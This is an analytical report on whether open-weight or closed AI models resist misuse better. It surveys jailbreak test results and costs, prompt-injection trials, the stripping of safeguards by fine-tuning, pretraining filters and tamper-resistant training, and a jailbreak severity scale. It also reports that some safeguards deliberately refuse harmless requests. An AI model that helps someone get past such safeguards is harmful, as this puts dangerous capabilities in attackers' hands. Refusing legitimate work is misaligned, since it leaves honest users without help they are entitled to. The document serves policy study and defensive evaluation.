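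Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that evaluation alone can solve this problem. They call the choice between a few powerful companies and unrestricted open models a false dichotomy, because people who want safety and people who fear concentrated power both have good reasons. They argue that regulators cannot judge the evidence if nearly everyone who understands the most advanced models works for the companies that build them.

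They therefore propose permanently funded public-interest institutions that would do advanced research, train experts and share knowledge without always releasing weights. They cite two precedents: patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work, and medicine, where companies develop drugs but outsiders help to validate them. Both authors work in academia, which would probably gain from such funding. The plan would also be expensive, given what it costs to train a leading model, and they do not claim to have worked out the design.

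### Is the new question neutral?

A sceptic can object that this question only moves the old dispute into the definitions, because either side can choose the definition it likes and present its old opinion as a measurement. For example, only the host of a model can monitor all its use and recall it, so if "sustain" requires those powers, every open model fails before anyone tests it. If "transparently" requires that anybody can examine a model from the inside, every closed model fails, because that takes published weights.

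Whether an open or closed model does better can depend on whether it is judged on how well it resists attack or on how freely outsiders can test it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude clearly resisted attack better, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the GLM tests without permission, while repeating the Claude tests requires access that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, can withdraw.

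The best reply is to define the terms by results. "Sustain" would then be measured by how much harm gets through over time, whether or not the developer can recall the model. An open model could pass if it cannot do much harm even without its safeguards.

OpenAI used roughly this reasoning for gpt-oss, the open model it released in 2025. Before release, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues point out that hundreds of copies with the safeguards removed have appeared since. Those copies do not refute OpenAI's claim, because the company had tested for the possibility that people would remove the safeguards. But the claim is weakened because OpenAI judged the results by its own framework, without outside oversight.

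A closed developer could also meet the demand for transparency without publishing its weights. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest letting trusted researchers examine a model's internal workings under secure arrangements. This would provide much less transparency if the developer chose the researchers or could end their access when it disliked their findings.

The reply works well for models with modest abilities, which could pass under either kind of release. For very dangerous models it makes the question fair, but the open route is harder because open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues concede. Before publishing a model that could help to kill thousands of people, its developer would have to show that no altered copy could do so. A closed developer has to show that its service resists attack and that nobody can steal the weights. That is also difficult, but the developer can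 start with a few customers and stop if the evidence worsens.

This does not make the question biased, any more than a fire test is biased against wooden doors. The developer of a closed model should get credit for monitoring and recall only as far as it uses them well. It also has to keep producing evidence for as long as it offers the model, while the developer of an open model needs most of its evidence before the first download.

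## How well do safeguards hold when someone attacks them?

An attacker can try a jailbreak on any model they can access. Tampering with a model usually requires a copy of its weights, so it mainly threatens open models. Testers focus most on universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies explains that these let a user carry out harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model, which is far worse than getting a single bad answer. Testers usually measure a model's resistance by how much money or expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

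### The layers around a closed model

Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5 with access controls, refusal training, classifiers and later monitoring of use. The classifiers are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. They sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. Ransomware is in the prohibited group, so the classifiers should stop the man from the earlier example. The second group covers work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its own systems. Anthropic blocks this too for now, because it cannot yet allow it only for people it knows to be honest. The third group includes searches for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic considers this group low-risk but still blocks a large share of it. The fourth group, ordinary defensive work such as fixing known flaws, should get through.

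Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless requests. It requires a request to look clearly safe before it can pass, which it calls the safety margin. This stops more attacks but also turns away more honest customers. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. Part of a model's resistance to attack therefore comes from refusing legitimate requests, and a test that counts only successful attacks will favour the model that refuses the most.

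OpenAI also combines refusal training with classifiers and later detection of abuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations as well as its text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training methods for the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model is stricter with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

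### Four closed models under the same attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four closed models in the same way. The team collected 67 techniques, most of them from published research, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

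The testers tried each attack on a small sample of harmful requests, then ran only the successful ones on the full set of 360. The requests covered five areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
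|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and nearly half were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheapest jailbreak, which got Grok to help with cyberattacks, cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a beginner would pay.

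AI judges decided which attacks had worked. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failed ones as successes, so the true totals may be higher. The judges checked whether an answer was specific and usable, but not whether it was correct. Some answers counted as successes may therefore have been useless to a criminal, but that could hardly explain a difference between 385 and none.

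A newer model is not always harder to break. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes improvements in resistance to investment in engineering. Timm and colleagues similarly note that the two strongest models in their test followed more than a year of work on layered defences.

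GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the finished service. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough. But if the 59% mostly reflects refusal training, as OpenAI's description suggests, the classifiers around the model must have stopped many attacks that the model alone would not have.

FAR.AI concludes that the public's protection depends on the weakest capable model an attacker can reach, because an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. By this reasoning, closed weights did little to keep dangerous help from attackers in July 2026, since two of the four leading closed models were so cheap to break.

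### Why "none found" is not "none exists"

Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 had not produced a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, which doesn't sell a competing model, got a result that supports this claim. But neither result rules one out. After 1,000 random attempts failed, up to 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations (0.3%) could still work, at 95% confidence. The expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely, but they can't show that none would work.

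FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers, which can be more powerful. GPT-5.5 shows why this gap matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in that model either, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

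Something similar happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing time, or about 80 years on a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to its system card, *GPT-5.6*. Yet the security company Penligent reports from the same document that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced these attacks and took measures against them before release, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI later failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps partly because of those measures and partly because its attacks were simpler.

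The number of hours therefore means little unless we know who did the testing and what they were allowed to try. We may learn more from AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 than from a thousand hours of routine attempts. But we can't assume AISI could break Fable 5 as quickly, because the two models have different safeguards.

Anthropic's models resisted most attacks, but not all, in a large automated test. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports hundreds of thousands of attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The results are compatible with Anthropic's claim, because an attack can succeed on some requests without being universal.

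UK AISI has the longest public record of expert attacks. In December 2025 it reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was taking much longer for some models and some kinds of request. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed for a jailbreak on biological misuse rose about 40-fold (from 10 minutes to 7 hours, according to Davies). The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was for cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that progress has since stopped.

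An attack that takes seven hours is a serious obstacle for an angry teenager, but a team working for a hostile government could finish it in a day. On a hosted service, the attacker also risks being banned during those hours.

### Open models against jailbreaks

Open models can be hard to jailbreak. In *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of many models, two of Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 out of 100 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. The best closed model in the test, Claude 4.5, scored 98.5, while GPT-5 scored 90.2 and Gemini 3 scored 70.4. One of the three kinds of attack adapts to its target, and against it Gemini 3 scored 20 and the two Qwen models scored 98 and 99. Another open model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 51.8 overall, so scores vary as widely among open models as among closed ones. All three kinds of attack were already known, and developers can train their models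 to resist known attacks.

Results also depend on how many messages the attacker sends. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open models for the technology company Cisco. Multi-message attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. A model that refuses the first request may still comply later, as the closed models did in the GAO's covert tests.

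The most detailed government test of an open model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open model at the time.

CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker would have gained little from them. CAISI also tried to take control of the model as an agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none of the 31 public attacks of this kind succeeded. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models against attacks that CAISI's software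 tailored to each model, but not as long as the closed American models.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The model did not refuse any of them. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

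In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which could serve both research and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Those refusals are good news about misuse, but they also kept SaferAI from measuring how dangerous Opus 4.7 would be if its safeguards failed.

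Differences in wording most likely explain why SaferAI's result appears to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose, but its exploit tasks did not, and SaferAI's tasks may have been more like the exploit tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse people who say they want to do harm, which few competent criminals will say.

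Other models have the same weakness. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology. The organisation asked 27 models, 23 of them open, for help with terrorism, without using any jailbreaks. The models fulfilled 17% of requests when the stated reason was to cause harm and 42% when it was to do research, although the technical content was the same. In another 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest.

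CAISI's comparison also combines the effects of training and filters. CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers on, as the public would use them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. Both setups are realistic for an attacker, but we can't tell from the results whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully or whether the missing filters explain the difference. CAISI says that Z.ai's own service might have given other results.

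Hosting a model does not help much if the host has weak filters. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI of Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3, before the weights were public. The safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits.

The help GLM-5.2 gave was less dangerous because its abilities were limited. It scored 21.4% on a test of exploit building, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the two Claude models without their classifiers to measure their full ability. But by September, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits on its own, according to Fasano and colleagues, and its safeguards were still easy to get past.

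### What it costs to remove the safeguards

These results for open models all come from tests of the original weights. CAISI calls its findings a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs the model themselves can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test versions altered this way. Tech Against Terrorism included two models with their refusals removed in its trial, and they fulfilled 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

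The best-known cost figure for removing a model's safeguards is for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. Researchers removed its safeguards for less than $200 with a single graphics card, and its refusal rate fell to about 1%. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters, so we can't assume the same cost applies to it, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a leading open model of 2026. However, *Guardrails Under Test* reports that large open models have lost their safeguards within days of release, and that researchers have shown targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It is not publicly known whether targeted removal works as well on the newest and largest models.

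The cost of removing an open model's safeguards matters less than it seems, because only one person has to pay it. Stripped versions circulate on the same websites as the originals, so everyone else needs only a download and enough computing power to run it. Removing the safeguards can make a model perform worse, which gives some protection. Jailbreaks used to make models perform worse too, but Timm and colleagues cite research in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable.

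Finding a jailbreak costs an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to what it once cost to strip Llama 2 of its safeguards. But a jailbreak of a closed model works only until the developer blocks it, whereas a stripped model keeps working, as does an ordinary jailbreak of an open model. According to *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI found a fixed attack on the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro that an unskilled person could reuse for many different requests. In its own tests of recent open models, UK AISI found that safeguards were hardly an obstacle.

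Closed models share part of this weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. *Guardrails Under Test* describes one experiment in which ten harmful training examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning removed a commercial model's safeguards. The provider can detect such training and cut off the customer, but only if it monitors fine-tuning. A safety test of the standard model is also poor evidence of how safe the customised versions are. Toh and Jain make this point about open models, but it applies equally to closed models whose developers don't check what customers have trained.

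### How serious is a jailbreak?

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a disagreement about a single jailbreak. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says Amazon had reportedly found a way to make the model search for software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. The government treated this as a threat to national security. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and not universal. A hacker had also announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real one, because getting past a model's refusal in conversation is different from getting dangerous content past the classifiers.

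Developers and officials had no common measure for settling such disputes. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. If the answer is nowhere, the scoring stops at CJS-0.
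- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes specialists months to find gets zero.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

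Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This is why a simple count of jailbreaks is misleading. Hundreds of them may produce only what a search engine would, while a single one could help an expert attack a power grid. FAR.AI counts only jailbreaks that work on most requests in an area, but it does not measure how much the answers would help a real attacker. Many of the 385 jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 use the same techniques in different combinations, so one repair might block several. The count is good evidence that Grok's safeguards were weaker than Fable 5's, but we can infer little from it about how much harm the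 jailbreaks would cause.

The new scale covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic has an interest in the ratings it produces. If the company was right about the jailbreak behind the June order, the scale would probably rate it CJS-0, as Anthropic had maintained. That does not make the scale wrong, but someone other than a developer should do the scoring.

Another problem with the scale is that a jailbreak's severity score can fall because the world has become more dangerous. Once an open model with weak safeguards can build a certain kind of exploit, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from Claude adds little danger, so it scores lower even though Claude's safeguards are no better than before. Measuring marginal risk has the same weakness.

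Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks, but its four questions are also useful for an open model whose safeguards have been removed. Anyone can find such a model, it takes no skill to make it answer, and it refuses almost nothing, so it would score high on every question except perhaps the one about capability gain. The developer also cannot repair it, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level. The risk from an open model therefore depends almost entirely on what the model can do, unless its developer can make the safeguards much harder to remove.

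## Can a downloadable model be made hard to turn to harm?

Refusal training is easy to remove from a published model, so researchers have tried to build models that lack dangerous knowledge from the start or are slow to learn it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe 16 unsolved problems in this field. They expect that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard. The practical aim is therefore to make tampering so laborious that few people manage it.

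### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the developer removes certain texts beforehand, such as those about making viruses more infectious, the model never learns what was in them. An attacker then has to teach the model those facts, which is harder than getting it to stop refusing.

In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their software searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". The stricter filter removed any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small AI model to recheck some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering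 took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on exam questions about biology relevant to weapons, but about as well on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The team then trained them on the kind of text the filter had removed, using 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to fill a few thousand books. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, so filtering also protects against customers accidentally weakening a model.

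O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, because even the fairly harmless documents and exam questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. The difficulty of getting text might stop an amateur but would not stop a government, and, as with refusals, only one attacker has to succeed.

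Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered well when testers gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. This is a serious weakness now that many AI agents can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the document could also read it without AI, but a novice may need help to understand it. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a harmful topic, kept the models from using the supplied text. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

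Leaving texts out of the training data also works better for keeping a model from learning facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not reliably harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge.

Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the open version of ESM3 leaves out many viral proteins. Researchers later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows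 how much the filter had achieved, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Pretraining is expensive, so developers would rather protect a model they have already finished. One method is unlearning, which trains the model further until it does badly on a dangerous topic. This seems to hide the knowledge more than remove it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI and Z.ai, cites research in which as few as ten training examples broke leading unlearning methods.

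Another method simulates attacks during training, so that the model learns more slowly from a real one. O'Brien and colleagues left the best-known version out of their comparison because it takes a lot of computing power and because, in earlier tests, it had struggled to withstand retraining and had made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got better results in *DETER* by starting during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out the most medical fifth of their training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also used some of the removed texts in one step that made the model worse at predicting them. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, this had little effect on general ability, but it hurt performance in biology somewhat more.

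An attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this protection as to undo filtering alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, or the length of 15 to 20 novels. Every method tested eventually failed.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

If a developer filters virology out of a model's training data, vaccine laboratories lose that knowledge too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, AE Studio and Anthropic, 2026) tests a way to avoid this by adding a small module to the model for each sensitive field. In the main experiment, text labelled as virology always changed the virology module but changed the rest of the model only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ended up in the module. A developer could give the complete model to trusted laboratories and publish the weights without the virology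 module.

The team made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Without a given module, the model was about as weak in that field as a model trained on filtered data, and nearly as good as an ordinary model at everything else. Producing the same five versions by filtering would have taken five training runs instead of one.

Modules also helped when labels were missing, as they would be in practice. With half the training data unlabelled, the model without its modules predicted text from the removed fields as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With filtering instead of modules, the figure was 85%. Once a module specialises in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts too. But 60% is far from zero, probably in part because general patterns of English are enough to predict much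 of a virology paper.

In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic mentioned this work as a possible way to make open models safer. But Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, or whether the method works in the largest models. They think a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily.

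Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory adapted the idea to existing models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). Many large models contain hundreds of small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The team added new experts, moved dangerous knowledge into them and then deleted those experts. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this and a light round of unlearning cut the score on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Its general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

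Most of that loss was in related subjects. In another model, Intern-S2, the version without the added experts scored 68.2% in biology and health subjects, while a version treated only with unlearning scored 85.8%, a difference large enough for a medical student to notice.

In their main result, the Qwen3.5 score on hazardous biology rose to only 42.8% after further training on 250 million tokens, while it returned to 78.3% with the best competing method. But the team kept the extra experts attached during this training and deleted them afterwards, which removed much of the relearned knowledge. Only the developer can train the model this way. When the team trained it without those experts, as a downloader would have to, the score rose to 63.0%. The training data also contained no life-science material, so a deliberate attacker would probably recover more.

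### How much tampering have these methods withstood?

| Experiment | Largest model | Further training in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtering | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens on the removed subject | The filtered models still resisted |
| Glarou and Jaggi: filtering plus suppression | 1 billion | Medical papers, until the model matched an unfiltered one | Matched after 2.09 million tokens (0.10 million with filtering alone) |
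| Roland and colleagues: removable modules | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens on each removed subject | Resisted about as well as filtering |
| Jin and colleagues: removable experts | 35 billion | 250 million tokens of ordinary text | Hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0% |

These token counts cannot be used to rank the methods. Filtering alone withstood 305 million tokens in one experiment and failed after 0.1 million in another, probably mainly because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with exam questions about dangerous biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which it may learn to do partly by picking up the papers' style. Developers who say their model withstands a certain amount of hostile training should therefore also say which ability the attacker was trying to restore.

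The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues found that removal worked better as their models grew, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards also grows with size. The failure of a safeguard would then allow more harm in a large model, even if the safeguard was harder to break.

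### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

A developer can remove most papers on dangerous viruses from the training data and still have a good general assistant. Hacking depends much more on skills that customers want. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand the code and how it could go wrong, and a programmer needs the same skills to fix the flaw. A model trained without any of this material would be a poor programming assistant. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attack and defence in cybersecurity.

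Experiments with removable parts give limited evidence that a downloadable model can be made hard to turn to harm. Jin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to guessing, with little loss of general ability. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted cybersecurity papers. Neither team tested whether a model could still break into a computer, which it might manage with general programming skill and a manual.

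The most promising protections for open models therefore work best against biological misuse. They offer much less protection against cyberattacks, even though GLM-5.3 can already build complete exploits.

### Testing the worst case before release

Any safeguard in the weights may fail, so a developer also needs to know how dangerous its model would be without safeguards. OpenAI tried to find this out in 2025 by training gpt-oss as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, and found that it could keep its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and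 another at hacking.

They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open R1.

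The hacking version was no better than o3. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and extra training in cybersecurity barely helped. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and stopped too early. This is further evidence that hacking skill depends on general ability. The result may therefore not hold for later models, which are much better at long tasks.

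OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights.

The tests also gave less encouraging evidence about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a large collection still contains a lot of biology. But we learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless the developer also says how thoroughly. A filtered model could also get the facts it lacks through web browsing, which accounted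 for much of the biology version's improvement.

Even a careful test of this kind can underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a later attacker can apply better ones to the same weights. But they did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could already do. That made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that it added little risk.

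A deeper problem with the comparison to existing models is that they are what Özcan and colleagues call "a moving target". Each new open model can raise the baseline for the next, as with DeepSeek's release rule. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. A developer that used those models as its baseline would be relying on models whose worst case may never have been measured.

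Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI did this by testing gpt-oss against its High level, which does not rise when a competitor publishes something stronger. But OpenAI set that level itself, and a limit set and enforced by another body would protect better against drift. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing a necessary step before any release of open weights, and the results would at least give such a body evidence to judge.

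### Filters that the operator adds

Developers also offer separate filters for people who run open models. Mistral, a French company, has released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size.

A filter like this is useful to an operator who wants it. A school could use one to keep an open model from giving pupils dangerous answers, and a company that hosts open models could screen its customers' requests. Casper and colleagues say such tools are valuable to release with open models, but that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable them.

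## Does publishing the weights help attackers more than defenders?

Hacking is the dangerous ability that developers find hardest to keep out of an open model. But defenders need the same ability to find and repair flaws, so a strong open model helps both sides. Who gains more depends partly on timing. As long as the best hacking models are all closed, defenders can use them to repair their systems before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards.

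### How far open models trail at hacking

The capability gap is this head start, measured in months. Britain's AI Security Institute gave its first public estimate of the gap in hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks were suited to someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight to an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task.

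GLM-5.2 came out in June and did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

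Based on these results, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's costs could differ. For the price of one attempt at the network with Opus 4.5, someone could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help a great deal on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not if every attempt stalls at the same step.

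AISI trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks, because it has only a few networks and cannot always tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep to a long plan. The networks also had no staff to fight back and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real, well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than their results.

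### A forecast from the April jump

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model of equal ability would appear between August and November 2026.

AISI warned against relying on its figure in this way, because open models may take longer to match an unusually large jump than ordinary progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stayed at their usual distance behind the trend, they would need those seven months on top of their usual lag, and one would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

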